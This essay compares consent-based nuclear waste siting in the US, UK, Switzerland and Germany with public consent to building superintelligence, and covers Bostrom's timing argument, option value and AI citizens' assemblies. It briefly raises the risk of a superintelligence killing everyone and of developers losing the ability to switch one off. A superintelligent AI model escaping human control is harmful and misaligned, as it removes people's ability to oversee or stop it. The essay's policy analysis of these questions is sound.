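The United States tried to overrule a refusal. A 1982 law required the Department of Energy to compare possible repository sites and eventually identify two, partly so that no single region would take all the waste. *Lessons from the Nuclear Waste Negotiator Era of the 1990s* (Bowen, 2024) describes how this plan failed. In May 1986 the energy secretary announced a shortlist of three western sites for the first repository and suspended the search for the second, apparently under pressure from eastern states. In December 1987 Congress used a budget bill to make Yucca Mountain in Nevada the only site the department could study. None of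 that year's 28 or more nuclear waste bills had contained the wording. Al Swift, a congressman from Washington State, which had one of the other shortlisted sites, said the bill showed what could happen to a small state "when 49 other states decide it's a target".

Nevada had a veto, but Congress could override it by a simple majority in each house. President George W. Bush approved the site in February 2002, and Governor Kenny Guinn vetoed it in April. The House overrode him 306 to 117, and the Senate 60 to 39. Such a veto gives little protection, because representatives of the other states can usually outvote the host and have an obvious reason to do so.

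Nevada kept fighting through the courts and in Congress. One of its senators, Harry Reid, became Senate majority leader in 2007, and President Obama's administration moved to abandon the project. Congress has provided no money to advance it since 2010. Spent fuel remains at about 70 reactor sites, although the government was supposed to start collecting it in January 1998. By September 2020 the government had paid power companies almost $9 billion in damages for the delay, according to *Can Collaboration Succeed in Siting a Spent Nuclear Fuel Facility* (2025).

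Supporters of Yucca Mountain can reasonably object that the rock was never shown to be unsuitable. In 2015 the nuclear regulator's staff finished a review that found the design met most requirements; the main exceptions were land and water rights. If every state can refuse, the country may never have a repository, and the communities beside the reactors will keep waste they never agreed to store permanently. But Congress had abandoned the comparison of sites, which might have convinced Nevadans that their state was chosen for its geology and not because it had few votes.

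The Trump administration now wants to look for willing states, Northey and Camacho (2026) reported in July in *Leaked document reveals White House nuclear waste plan*. The next day, the U.S. Department of Energy's *Nuclear Lifecycle Innovation Campuses Contenders Announced* (2026) named Utah, Tennessee, Oklahoma, Louisiana and Idaho as possible hosts of nuclear industry campuses, which could include waste disposal. Twenty-six states submitted 28 applications, but the agreements with the five are non-binding, according to Orrick's *DOE Selects Five Finalist States for Nuclear Lifecycle Innovation Campuses* (2026). A state's interest in a package of factories and jobs also doesn't mean it has agreed to take waste. Yucca Mountain remains the only repository site named in law, and Nevada Democrats have reintroduced a bill to change that, according to Boger (2026) in *Dems look to repeal Yucca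 Mountain as Trump admin shifts nuclear hopes*.

### The Nuclear Waste Negotiator

The law that singled out Nevada also created the post of Nuclear Waste Negotiator, to find a state or tribe that would volunteer to host a repository or a temporary store. The Negotiator could offer almost any terms, subject to approval by Congress, and hosts could withdraw at any time. The post stayed vacant until August 1990, when David Leroy, a former lieutenant governor of Idaho, took it with about half of its original five years left.

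Leroy offered grants of up to $100,000 for a first study of a temporary store. By April 1993, 29 counties and tribes had applied for money, but almost nobody had asked about a permanent repository. Three counties got as far as a study:

- In Grant County, North Dakota, voters removed the commissioners who had agreed to it.
- In San Juan County, Utah, the commissioners wanted to continue but Governor Michael Leavitt opposed them.
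- In Fremont County, Wyoming, a citizens' group recommended more study and a countywide vote. Governor Michael Sullivan stopped the process, and Leroy chose not to fight a governor in order to negotiate with a county.

Leavitt argued that a place that agrees to a study is more likely to end up with the waste, even if the rules allow it to withdraw, and gave Yucca Mountain as his example. His concern was reasonable because the right to withdraw depended on the government keeping its word, and Congress had just broken its earlier promises to Nevada.

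Most of the grants went to tribes, whose participation governors could not veto. Two of them, the Mescalero Apache in New Mexico and the Skull Valley Band of Goshutes in Utah, applied for the most advanced grants. Congress abolished those grants in October 1993, largely because New Mexico's delegation objected to the Mescalero application. The Skull Valley Band later obtained a federal licence for a storage site, but Utah's opposition kept it from being built.

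Leroy's successor, Richard Stallings, had 15 months in the job. He told Bowen that he could offer a package worth around a billion dollars and almost had a deal when the Department of Energy shut down his effort. Nobody can check how close he was, because no governor made a public commitment. Still, the two negotiators had less than five years in total, which gave them little chance of finishing a task that took Finland and Sweden decades.

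### When the locals agree and the region refuses

Something similar happened in north-west England. The British government invited communities to volunteer for a repository, and the only councils that took part in the resulting search were Cumbria County Council and two borough councils within the county, Copeland and Allerdale. Copeland contains Sellafield, which already holds most of the country's high-level waste. In a 2012 Ipsos MORI poll, 68% of Copeland's residents and 53% of people across Cumbria favoured continuing the search.

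On 30 January 2013, Copeland's executive voted 6 to 1 to go ahead with the next stage of the search for an underground nuclear waste site in west Cumbria, and Allerdale's executive also agreed. The county's cabinet voted 7 to 3 against. The government had promised to proceed only if both the borough and county councils agreed, so the search there ended. County leaders doubted that the local rock was suitable and worried about the reputation of the Lake District. They also pointed out that the right to withdraw was not yet in law. The next stage would have consisted mostly of desk studies, but the county refused it because it did not trust that it could withdraw later.

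It is hard to say who should have prevailed. Copeland's residents lived closest to the waste and would have got most of the jobs, but the effects on roads, tourism and groundwater could have reached beyond the borough. In 2014 the government adopted a new policy that no single level of local government should be able to block the others. By 2022 its waste agency was again working with community groups in Copeland and Allerdale.

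Switzerland went further and abolished the veto that had blocked a nuclear waste repository. In the 1990s its waste organisation, Nagra, wanted to bury low- and intermediate-level waste under the Wellenberg, a mountain in the small canton of Nidwalden. Voters in the host municipality, Wolfenschiessen, were in favour, but the canton's voters rejected the repository by about 52% to 48% in 1995 and even an exploratory tunnel, by a wider margin, in 2002. A nuclear law that took effect in 2005 removed the cantons' veto. The federal government and parliament now decide, and opponents can force a national referendum by collecting 50,000 signatures.

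The argument for this change was that the country's waste should go into the safest rock, and a willing canton may have poor rock. In 2022 Nagra chose Nördlich Lägern, north of Zurich, and in 2024 it applied for a general licence. A national vote would give the decision a democratic basis, but it has the same weakness as Nevada's veto, since people who live far from the site can outvote those who live above it. Superintelligence would affect the whole world, so there would be no such distant voters, but a country that expects most of the benefits could still outvote or ignore the rest.

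### Germany's timetable

In 1977 the government of Lower Saxony picked a salt dome at Gorleben, near the East German border, as the site for a German nuclear waste repository. Protests there went on for decades. In 2013 the national parliament passed a law that restarted the search and opened the whole country to consideration. A later version of the law set 2031 as the target for choosing a site. In 2020 the federal waste company, BGE, published a first list of 90 areas, covering 54% of Germany, which did not include Gorleben.

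Two years later BGE said it expected a decision between 2046 and 2068, and a 2024 study for the government's oversight office put the earliest likely date at 2074. Most of this delay comes from comparing so much rock so carefully, with public consultation at each stage. Local opposition cannot explain it, because no municipality has been in a position to refuse. Germany's law gives residents many chances to speak, and regional conferences can demand that officials re-examine a proposal, but parliament makes the final choice. Randomly selected citizens also sit on a national committee that monitors the process.

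After Gorleben, a quicker search might well have met the same distrust. But the licences for Germany's temporary stores begin to run out in the 2030s, and because the search is slow, the towns with those stores will then face decades of extra storage without having agreed to it.

### The Swiss payment survey

The best-known study of paying people to accept nuclear waste also took place around Wellenberg. In 1993 the economists Bruno Frey and Felix Oberholzer-Gee surveyed 305 people living near the proposed site. They asked whether people would vote to accept the repository in their own community if parliament decided to build it there, and 50.8% said yes. They then asked the same people again, adding that parliament would pay every resident a yearly sum, and acceptance fell to 24.6%. The sum varied between respondents, from about $2,200 to $6,500.

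The interviewers raised the offer for everyone who had refused it, and only one person changed their answer, which suggests that people were not holding out for more money. Frey and Oberholzer-Gee concluded that many respondents had been willing to accept the repository as a civic duty, but disliked it as a paid transaction. In a second part of Switzerland, the drop in acceptance was smaller, from 41% to 27%.

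The result could have other explanations, because everyone answered both questions in the same order and no comparison group heard only the second version. Some people may have taken the generous offer as a hint that the site was more dangerous than they had thought, although the economists found little sign of this in their answers. Others may not have wanted to appear greedy to the interviewer. In an earlier Nevada survey by Howard Kunreuther and colleagues, offering yearly tax rebates of $1,000 to $5,000 made little difference to support for Yucca Mountain, so offering money does not always reduce support sharply.

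Real votes fit even less well with a simple rule that payment backfires. Wolfenschiessen supported the repository when offered money for the municipality, and Ignace agreed by almost four to one with C$170 million in its contract. Nobody knows how either place would have voted without the money. But both payments were for the community, while the survey offered cash to individuals, which looks more like buying votes. The survey is good evidence that payment can offend people who were ready to help, but it gives no reliable estimate of how often this happens. An AI company that offered the public a dividend in return for accepting superintelligence would run the same risk.

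### Whether consent gets better results

Successful cases are a poor test of whether consent-based siting works where compulsion fails, because they leave out the places that asked for consent and made no progress. Supporters often argue that it does, and when a US government commission recommended the approach in 2012, it pointed to Canada, Finland and Sweden as countries that were making progress.

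| | Search has produced a site | Search stalled or ended |
|---|---|---|
| Hosts could refuse | Finland, Sweden, Canada | Cumbria, the US Negotiator, Wellenberg |
| A national government could overrule them | France, Switzerland since 2005 | Yucca Mountain, Gorleben |

France is a difficult case for supporters because its waste agency, Andra, applied in 2023 to build a repository near the village of Bure, where local councils have no veto and protesters have long fought the project. Sweden is also less clear-cut than it appears in the table, because its government could have overridden Östhammar in some circumstances.

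Ten cases are too few to show which method works better, especially as the countries differ in other ways. Bowen notes that Finland and Sweden have no state governments between the national and local levels. The United States does, and several of its attempts failed at the state level. The refusals do show that a yes from the people nearest a site is often not enough, and that governments that have broken one promise find it hard to get anyone to rely on the next. The case for asking hosts therefore rests more on their right to refuse than on any proven advantage in getting repositories built.

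### If "no" only restarts the search

Hoedl (2019) argues in *A social license for nuclear technologies* that anyone who seeks a community's consent must be open to rejection. In November 1978, after a long public debate, Austria held a referendum on whether to start up a finished nuclear power station at Zwentendorf. Chancellor Bruno Kreisky wanted a yes, but 50.5% voted no, and his government accepted the result. Parliament banned nuclear power the next month, and the plant has never operated. So a public can stop a technology even after someone has paid to build it, at least when one government controls whether it is used.

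In Sweden's search for a nuclear waste site, Storuman could keep the repository off its own land, but Swedes as a whole could not refuse to have one anywhere, because the search would continue until some municipality agreed. That is defensible for waste that already exists. Those who agree have consented to the site, even if nobody has consented to the programme.

The same practice would be much harder to defend for a step that people could decline to take. Suppose a proposal to build superintelligence had a 20% chance of winning any one vote, and its backers could keep trying, in the same country or in others. If the votes were independent, the chance of at least one yes in ten attempts would be 1 − 0.8¹⁰, or about 89%. Because a single yes would be permanent, the proposal could go ahead even if nine of the ten votes went against it.

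A permanent ban on asking again would be unreasonable, because evidence changes and voters can be wrong the first time. But the rules could make backers wait a fixed number of years before asking again, unless independent testers found that the risks had fallen. The rules could also require backers to win a second vote, some years after the first, before going ahead. In the same example, requiring a second vote would reduce the chance of approval over ten attempts from 89% to about 34%, though it would delay a good decision as well as a bad one.

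## Future generations and people who refuse

Even a fair vote with a high threshold doesn't secure the consent of people not yet born, who can't take part, or of people who vote no. Planners of nuclear repositories have argued about future generations for decades, because the waste will outlast every institution that now looks after it. They have said less about people who refuse, since a town that refuses can usually stay out of the project.

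### The duty to clean up

The usual argument for burying nuclear waste soon is about fairness between generations. Rodney Ewing, a mineralogist at Stanford, told Gaffney that the generations that benefit from nuclear power should pay for dealing with its waste and take part in the work. American law applied this principle in 1982 by charging power companies a tenth of a cent per kilowatt-hour of nuclear electricity. The companies paid until 2014, and younger Americans have inherited both the money and the waste.

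The duty to clean up doesn't settle how much danger one generation may leave to another. In 1995 the International Atomic Energy Agency adopted the principle that the predicted effects on future generations' health should be no worse than what is acceptable today. Ewing helped write a 2018 report that defined a safe repository as one with a health risk low enough to be acceptable "to today's population and future generations", though only today's population can say whether it accepts the risk.

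Nuclear power brings its benefits before its risks, and superintelligence might do the opposite. If it went well, people born afterwards would get most of the benefit, and if it killed everyone, they would never exist. The rule that those who benefit should carry the burden gives little guidance here, because nobody yet knows who would benefit.

### Consenting on someone else's behalf

In her 1993 book *Burying Uncertainty*, the philosopher Kristin Shrader-Frechette doubted that the present generation could consent to the permanent burial of nuclear waste on behalf of later ones. A parent can consent to a child's operation, but the parent is supposed to decide for the child's benefit. The present generation has already used the electricity, and sealing the tunnels would let it stop paying for storage, so it has an incentive to believe the tunnels are safe. Shrader-Frechette also thought geologists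 claimed to know too much about the distant future. She preferred to keep the waste in monitored, retrievable storage for about a century.

Her objection to the proxy is good, but it also applies to storage. Future people haven't agreed to guard the casks or replace them when they wear out, and a war could leave nobody to do it. Since no option has the consent of the unborn, the lack of it can't be a reason to choose one over another.

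Rost describes another approach, fiduciary theories of government, in which authority comes from a duty to act in other people's interests rather than from their consent. A trustee who manages an orphan's inheritance has this kind of authority, although the child never chose the trustee. Rost adds that the arrangement has to remain revocable. Future generations would be in the orphan's position. They could dismiss the trustee later, but that would help them only if the trustee hadn't already done something permanent.

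The philosopher Derek Parfit pointed out that large policies change who meets whom and therefore who is born. A woman whose well is contaminated by a waste repository in 2500 would probably not have existed if her ancestors had chosen a different energy policy, so it is hard to say that the policy made her worse off. Most people would still think the choice was wrong. Human extinction is harder to object to in terms of consent, because it would leave no later victims. The objection on behalf of the unborn has to be that it would be bad if there were no future people, which is a claim about value rather than consent.

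### Leaving the waste within reach

Retrievability means building a nuclear waste repository so that people can later remove the waste. In the late 1980s Sweden's advisory council on nuclear waste recommended a design that would make later checks and repairs unnecessary without making them impossible. French law requires a repository to stay reversible for at least 100 years, so that each generation can continue the work or change course. Germany wants its canisters to remain recoverable for 500 years after closure.

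Asse, an old salt mine in Lower Saxony, shows why this matters. Between 1967 and 1978 its operators put about 126,000 drums of low- and intermediate-level waste there, with little thought of taking them out. Water has been seeping in since the 1980s. In 2013 the German parliament ordered the operators to retrieve the drums, which will cost billions of euros, and they haven't started. Later generations might also want to retrieve spent fuel because it still contains a good deal of usable uranium and plutonium.

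Keeping nuclear waste retrievable makes it less safe. Operators have to pump and ventilate open tunnels, and the clay and concrete barriers give no protection until they are installed. If a war or an economic collapse drove the staff away, an open repository would be much more dangerous than a sealed one. Easy access would also help anyone who wanted the plutonium for a weapon, particularly after a few centuries, when the fuel has become less dangerous to handle. Later generations who are left the choice of whether to retrieve the waste therefore also have to guard it.

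Finland has given higher priority to sealing the waste away. Posiva's spokesman, Pasi Tuohimaa, told Gaffney that the plan is to leave no sign of the repository, so that nobody would know it was there. Later generations would have no maintenance to do, but they could hardly reconsider a decision they had never heard of. Sealing the tunnels one at a time, with a formal review before each closure, seems a better compromise.

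An AI developer can do something similar by keeping a model's weights on its own secure computers, so that it can still withdraw the model. For a superintelligence, this would work only if the developer could still switch it off.

### Japan's Future Design experiments

Since the 2010s the economist Tatsuyoshi Saijo and his colleagues in Japan have tested whether people decide differently when some of them speak for the future. They call the approach Future Design. In a laboratory experiment published in 2017, Yoshio Kamijo, Saijo and others arranged groups of three in a sequence, with each group representing one generation. A group could take a larger payment, which reduced what later groups could earn, or a smaller one, which did not. In some groups, one member had to negotiate for the later groups. About 60% of those groups chose the smaller payment, compared with 28% of the groups without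 such a member.

The effect is large, and participants played for real money. But asking someone to speak for later groups also strongly hints at what the experimenters hope to see. And in a version of the game in Bangladesh, a spokesperson for the future made little difference among city dwellers. They chose more generously when everyone first imagined being the next generation, said what they would want from the present one, and then decided as themselves.

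The best-known field trial took place in 2015 and 2016 in Yahaba, a town of about 27,000 people in northern Japan. Keishiro Hara, Saijo and colleagues had two groups of residents discuss the town's long-term plans as themselves, and two other groups discuss them as if they were living there in 2060. The present-day groups mostly wanted to fix current problems, such as shortages of childcare and elderly care. The 2060 groups were more willing to take on difficult projects and built more on the town's particular strengths. The two sides then negotiated a joint list of measures, more than half of which came from the 2060 groups. The town later set up a Future Strategy Office to keep using the method.

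Only a couple of dozen people took part in Yahaba, so the result is encouraging but not firm. Even in a larger trial, the residents of 2060 would be played by present-day people using their imaginations, and nobody from 2060 could correct them. This matters less for water pipes, which people will certainly still need. In an assembly on superintelligence, one member might speak for a grandchild who owes her life to an AI-designed drug, and another for a grandchild who was never born because the technology killed everyone. The exercise could make members take the long term more seriously, but it couldn't show them which of these futures to expect.

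An official with real powers could do more for future generations than an imaginary resident. From 2001 to 2006, Israel's parliament had a Commissioner for Future Generations, who could delay a bill by asking for time to examine it. Some members of parliament thought this gave the commissioner too much influence, and parliament didn't fill the post again, which shows that any office speaking for future people depends on present people to keep it.

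### Is building without consent a wrong?

People alive now can refuse for themselves. According to Rost, Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute and the writers Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares hold that building superintelligence without humanity's explicit consent is an impermissible imposition. Truthdig's *The Tyrannical Race to Build Superintelligence* makes the accusation more angrily, contrasting Anthropic chief executive Dario Amodei's promise to "arm democracies with AI" with companies' decisions to proceed "without the consent of the people".

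The argument has three steps:

1. It is wrong to expose people to a serious danger without their permission.
2. Building superintelligence would expose everyone to a serious danger.
3. People have not given their permission.

Hardly anyone disputes the third step. The second step depends on how large the risk is. In *We Won't Know the Answers to AI's Most Important Questions* (2026), the AI safety researcher Geoffrey Irving puts the chance that smarter-than-human AI kills everyone at about 50%, while sceptics such as LeCun see little reason to expect it.

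The first step is too strong, because every driver exposes pedestrians to some risk of death without asking them. The Swedish philosopher Sven Ove Hansson has suggested a more workable rule, that people may expose someone to a risk if it belongs to a fair system of risk-taking that works to that person's advantage. Road traffic roughly passes this test, since most pedestrians also travel by car or bus and eat food delivered by lorry.

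Superintelligence would be less likely to pass this test. Engineers building it in California would impose a risk on a farmer in Malawi who imposes no comparable risk on them and has no guaranteed share of the benefits. The risk may also be far larger than the risk from traffic. Traffic kills about one person in 7,000 worldwide each year, so even a 1% chance of extinction would expose each person to about as much risk of death as 70 years of traffic.

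Rost also discusses Philip Pettit's idea of freedom, which supports Aguirre with a different argument. For Pettit, people are unfree if someone else has the power to interfere in their lives at will, even if that person never uses it or uses it kindly. A company that could gamble with everyone's lives would have this kind of power, so it would wrong people even if the gamble turned out well.

### Unanimity and the costs of delay

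If consent meant that every person had to agree, nobody could ever build superintelligence or carry out any large public project. There are about six billion adults, so even if only one in a million refused, 6,000 people would refuse. Infants can't consent at all, and many people live under governments that would answer for them.

In *The choice before us*, the closing chapter of his essay on superintelligence, *Keep the Future Human* (2025), Aguirre proposes global limits on AI's general capability. Humanity could still go further later, with strong safety guarantees and "after a meaningful global dialogue". This is collective consent, and Aguirre doesn't seem to want unanimity. But the world has no accepted rule for deciding such a question, so a dialogue would have to start by agreeing on one.

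A long delay would also burden people who never agreed to it. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) proposes a treaty that could postpone superintelligence for decades. It lists the drawbacks as the loss of beneficial AI capabilities, some danger of authoritarian abuse, and costs to industry and financial markets. A woman with early Alzheimer's disease might lose her only chance of a cure. If imposing any serious burden required everyone's consent, both building superintelligence and banning it would be wrong, so the rule could not help decide between them.

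Supporters of a ban can answer that harming people is worse than failing to help them. A company that decides not to build superintelligence takes nothing from the woman with Alzheimer's, who had no right to demand that it take the risk. A government ban is harder to defend in this way because it stops other people who are willing to try, much as a guard might keep a doctor away from a patient. The guard would still be right to do this if the treatment might kill everyone else on the ward.

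Aguirre's claim is therefore convincing if it doesn't require giving each person a veto. Anyone who wants to impose a large and permanent risk on the whole world owes people a fair say and reasons they could accept. Those who want to wait also owe people reasons, particularly the sick, but they need less justification because people can end a delay.

### The case against waiting

In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2026) argues in detail against a long delay. He points out that 170,000 people die every day, about 62 million a year, and that medicine designed by a superintelligence might save many of them. He has warned about superintelligence for decades and still thinks it could kill everyone, but he compares humanity to a patient with severe heart disease for whom refusing a risky operation is also dangerous.

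In his simplest calculation, people alive today would live about 40 more years on average without superintelligence. If superintelligence cured ageing, and people kept the death rate of healthy 20-year-olds, they would live another 1,400 years on average. Let *x* be the chance that building it kills everyone at once. Building it immediately then gives people longer lives on average than never building it if (1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40, which is true for any *x* below about 97%.

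This figure depends mostly on the 1,400 years. If success gave people only 20 extra years, the limit would be about 33%. The calculation also assumes that the thousandth year of life is worth as much as the coming year. Bostrom concedes that few people would accept a coin toss between doubling their remaining years and dying immediately. When he gives less weight to the later years of a long life, the optimal delays in his model are longer.

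The more useful models are about when to build. Waiting lets safety research reduce the risk, but people die in the meantime. If the research goes very fast, a short wait is enough. If it goes very slowly, waiting achieves little, so in Bostrom's model it is usually better to build sooner, unless the risk is so extreme that it is better never to build. The best delay is longest between these two cases, when progress is slow but real, and even then it is usually less than ten years.

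Bostrom would also prefer to pause after developers have finished the system but before they deploy it, because he expects safety research to go fastest then. He therefore thinks they should reach that stage quickly and then wait for some months or a few years. This is sensible if they can study the system without losing control of it, which pessimists doubt. He also lists many ways a pause could go wrong. Research might move to less careful countries, enforcement might require an oppressive system of control, or a short moratorium might become a permanent ban.

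Waiting harms some people more than others. Bostrom notes that people who are old, sick or poor have more to gain from an early attempt and less to lose. A healthy 25-year-old in Oslo can probably wait ten years for a cure, but an 80-year-old with cancer can't. A public process that included only people afraid of AI would miss this. Bostrom adds that some old people would still prefer to wait for the sake of their grandchildren.

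Bostrom's heart patient, however, decides only for herself. Developing superintelligence would be like operating on everybody at once, including people who feel well and have said no. A surgeon who operates on an unwilling patient commits an assault even if the operation succeeds. His figures could give people a reason to consent, but they are not a substitute for consent.

The figures also count only people who are already alive. In his preface to the version of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* on the forum LessWrong, Bostrom explains that he set aside the question of which timing would minimise the risk of extinction. When he included future people in a 2003 paper, he reached almost the opposite conclusion, estimating that reducing the risk of extinction by one percentage point would be worth a delay of more than ten million years because so many people could live afterwards. Much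 of the case for speed therefore depends on leaving out future people, who can't speak for themselves.

Delay would also do less harm if medicine improved without superintelligence. Bostrom accepts that waiting 50 years might make sense if effective anti-ageing treatments were on the way. Aguirre's limits would still allow AI tools for medicine and research, so deaths could fall below today's level during a delay.

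### What waiting can teach

Economists use the term option value for the benefit of keeping a choice open until more is known. Suppose an irreversible project has a 70% chance of bringing a benefit of 100 and a 30% chance of causing a loss of 200. Acting now has an expected value of 0.7 × 100 − 0.3 × 200 = 10, so it is better than never acting.

Now suppose the decision-makers can wait at a cost of *c*, and that there is a probability *q* that they then learn whether the project is good or bad. If they learn the truth, they go ahead only if it is good, which is worth 0.7 × 100 = 70 on average. If they learn nothing, they act on the original odds, which is worth 10. The value of waiting is therefore:

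70*q* + 10(1 − *q*) − *c* = 10 + 60*q* − *c*

This is better than acting now whenever 60*q* is greater than *c*. The 60 is the expected loss that good information would prevent, which is a 30% chance multiplied by a loss of 200.

| Chance of learning the truth | Cost of waiting | Value of waiting | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 10 | 30 | Wait |
| 50% | 40 | 0 | Act now |
| 10% | 3 | 13 | Wait |
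| 10% | 10 | 6 | Act now |

The second row roughly describes someone who thinks many people will die during the delay. In the last row, the delay does little harm, but people learn too little from it to make it worthwhile. A person who expected a loss of 300 instead of 200 would value acting now at −20 and would refuse. Even this person should wait and investigate, rather than give up the project for good, if 70*q* is greater than *c*.

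The chance of learning in time, *q*, is probably the hardest number to estimate for superintelligence. Irving warns that the answers to the most important questions will come too late. If he is right, *q* is small, and a delay on its own would add little safety. But *q* also depends on what people do during the delay. They might learn much more from one year of serious testing than from ten years without safety research.

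Test results can also mislead. In one of Bostrom's models, a system with a 20% chance of causing a catastrophe would pass a safety test four times out of five. Such tests can identify an extremely dangerous system, but they can't reliably distinguish a 10% risk from a 20% one. Each further year of waiting has its own downsides and its own chance of producing new evidence, so anyone imposing a moratorium should state which questions it is meant to answer and set dates for reviewing them.

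The calculation also assumes that a single decision-maker bears the losses from waiting and receives the benefits. But the losses would fall mostly on people who die during the delay, and the benefits would go to those who survive it. A net benefit wouldn't mean that the people who die had agreed to the delay.

### Refusing a global risk

Consent-based siting can respect a refusal like Storuman's because the waste can go somewhere else, and a resident of Östhammar who couldn't bear to live near the repository could at least move away. A country's refusal of superintelligence can't work like this. If the refusal is binding, it stops the project for everyone, including dying people who want the cure. If the project continues, the country faces the same danger as the rest of the world, and no payment could make up for extinction.

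## Deliberation on AI so far and whether it could reach world scale

Ideally, people everywhere would have a say in a decision about superintelligence. Companies, universities and local governments have held deliberations on AI, but each involved a few thousand people at most and dealt mainly with how to use the technology.

### What sponsors have asked the public

AI companies ran the largest public deliberation exercises on AI. Landemore's *How To Give Everyday People A Say In AI Governance* describes those run by Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta. She advised OpenAI's programme and thinks all three companies could have gone much further.

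| Sponsor | Participants | Question | Result | Effect so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, 2023 | About 1,000 Americans | What principles should a chatbot follow? | A public "constitution" | Anthropic trained a test model on it, but a small team still writes the constitution for its main models |
| OpenAI, Democratic Inputs to AI, 2023 | 10 teams, chosen from nearly 1,000 applicants | How could the public help set rules for AI? | Prototypes | Nothing on the scale of OpenAI's user base |
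| Meta, Community Forums, 2023 and 2024 | Over 1,000 people from several countries each time | How should chatbots treat users, cultures and personal data? | Participants' considered opinions | Landemore reports none |
| EPFL, a Swiss technical university, with the University of Geneva, November 2025 | 40 residents of French-speaking Switzerland | Which AI issues matter most, and what should be done? | 20 proposals | Advice only |
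| University of Edinburgh, spring 2026 | 99 people, many from organisations with a stake in AI | How should Scotland and the UK develop and use AI? | Recommendations | Advice only |
| Snohomish County, Washington | 40 residents | How should the county government use AI? | 35 recommendations | Not yet known |
| State of California, Engaged California | Californians, online | How will AI affect work and society? | Under way | None yet |

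None of these sponsors asked whether anyone should build frontier AI, so none of the results provides the "strong public buy-in" that the Future of Life Institute wants. Anthropic's participants wrote short statements about how a chatbot should behave and voted on one another's. About half of the resulting principles matched those Anthropic's staff had written, and the model trained on the participants' principles was less biased in some areas than the standard one. The exercise was useful for designing a chatbot, but a participant who thought Anthropic should stop building such models had no obvious way to say so. Devine, Krasodomski-Jones and colleagues (2023), a team in OpenAI's programme, came closer to asking whether to build frontier AI when they asked who should make decisions about AI.

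The Scottish event recommended a citizens' assembly but was itself a one-day "stakeholder assembly", according to the University of Edinburgh's *Citizens’ assembly key to giving public a voice on AI*. Its participants came from government, the health service, finance, universities and civil society, as well as the general public. Besides a citizens' assembly, they wanted long-term public funding for AI skills and infrastructure, which is unsurprising from organisations that plan to use AI.

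Snohomish County chose its members at random. Over three weekends they approved 35 of more than 50 proposed recommendations, according to New America's *Assembling in the Age of AI*. Engaged California is a state-run online platform whose first subject was rebuilding after the 2025 Los Angeles fires (Weinberg 2026, *Realizing the Potential Gains of AI-Enabled Deliberative Democracy*). Its subject is now AI, Gardels reports in *AI Needs Public Feedback At Scale Before It’s Too Late*.

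### The Swiss assembly

The Swiss members chose their own topics, so they could have asked whether anyone should build more powerful AI. The EPFL AI Center's *Citizens' Assembly on artificial intelligence* (2026) describes how they spent four days narrowing eight groups of issues to five: the role of the state, access and education, work, telling human creations apart from AI's, and responsible use. They proposed a federal AI office, a levy on providers whose AI causes lasting job losses, and a label for work made by humans. In their introduction to the report, they say that AI may be developing too fast for politics and call for limits on AI's power to decide on its own.

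They went no further than that, although 63% of people who answered a survey beforehand were very worried that AI could become too powerful or uncontrollable. Perhaps they thought Switzerland had little influence over superintelligence. The briefings may also have influenced them. Marcel Salathé, a professor at the EPFL AI Center, gave the opening lecture on AI, and two politicians spoke about subjects such as data security and digital sovereignty.

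The members later proposed that AI research receive secure funding and named EPFL among the possible recipients. On average, they left with a more favourable view of AI. They rated EPFL's neutrality 9.8 out of 11, and nothing suggests that Salathé's lecture was slanted. But those ratings measure only how legitimate the process seemed to the members. An assembly on nuclear waste would look odd if a scientist from the waste company gave the opening lecture, even if the members found it fair.

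### What a larger sample can and can't do

Enríquez, Pei and Pentland (2026), in *Position*, put the usual size of a citizens' assembly at 50 to 200 people. A world assembly wouldn't have to be enormous to keep sampling error small, because the error depends on the number of members and hardly at all on the size of the population. Suppose that less than half of the public would approve a proposal after learning about it. A random assembly could still produce a majority in favour by bad luck:

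| Members | Chance of a false majority if 45% of the informed public would approve | Chance if 49% would approve |
|---|---|---|
| 40 | 21% | 39% |
| 100 | 13% | 38% |
| 200 | 7% | 36% |
| 1,000 | 0.07% | 25% |

An assembly of 1,000 voting by simple majority would almost never wrongly approve a proposal that 45% of the informed public supported, but it would often do so at 49%. Raising the threshold is a cheaper safeguard than adding members. If approval needed 60 votes out of 100, an assembly would approve a proposal with 45% public support only about 0.2% of the time. It would also reject most proposals that 55% of the informed public supported, but that seems acceptable when approval is permanent and rejection isn't.

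All these figures assume that everyone who receives an invitation accepts it. In Switzerland, the organisers wrote to 7,000 people. Of these, 734 answered the survey, and 177 of those who answered (2.5% of the original sample) volunteered for the assembly. About 49% of the volunteers had degrees, compared with 44% of those who answered the survey, and people on the political right were less likely to volunteer. The lottery's quotas corrected the difference in education and some of the difference in politics, but not unmeasured differences such as curiosity about AI.

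A bigger assembly can make this problem worse. Suppose again that 45% of the informed public would approve a proposal, but that these people are one and a half times as likely to volunteer as the rest. They would then make up about 55% of the volunteers. An assembly of 100 drawn from this pool would wrongly show a majority in favour about 82% of the time. An assembly of 1,000 would do so almost every time, and people would be more confident in its result because of its size.

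Translation raises a similar difficulty. If interpreters translate "safe" with a word that means "certified" in one language and "harmless" in another, members may vote for the same sentence and mean different things. Adding more speakers of each language doesn't help. Organisers would have to test the wording in each language beforehand and ask members to explain in their own words what they think they are voting on.

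Members also need to be free to disagree with their own governments. A member from a country that jails dissidents might hesitate to say that its leading AI company should stop. A secret ballot would protect that person's vote, but other members still wouldn't hear the argument the person was afraid to make. Written discussion under pseudonyms could help if the government couldn't trace the messages.

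### The Global Assembly of 2021

The closest thing so far to a world citizens' assembly met online in late 2021 to discuss the climate and ecological crisis. Because there is no register of the world's adults, the organisers first used a computer lottery to choose 100 points on the map, weighted towards densely populated areas. Near each point, a local organisation recruited several willing people in the street or at home. A second lottery then chose one person for each point, so that the 100 members roughly matched the world's population on sex, age, education and views on climate change.

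This method reached people who would never have answered an online advertisement, and the local organisations helped members who had no computer or reliable internet connection. But those organisations decided whom to approach, so if a charity mostly asked people it already knew, the second lottery couldn't correct that bias.

The members wrote a declaration, which the organisers presented at the UN climate conference in Glasgow. Governments had not promised to reply to it, and it had little visible effect on the negotiations. The Global Citizens' Assembly, which carries on the idea, now supports the Citizens' Track on AI, a campaign to give citizens' deliberation a place in international AI governance. Connected by Data, the campaign's interim secretariat, has proposed five models, including one in which citizens would review AI summits and scientific reports.

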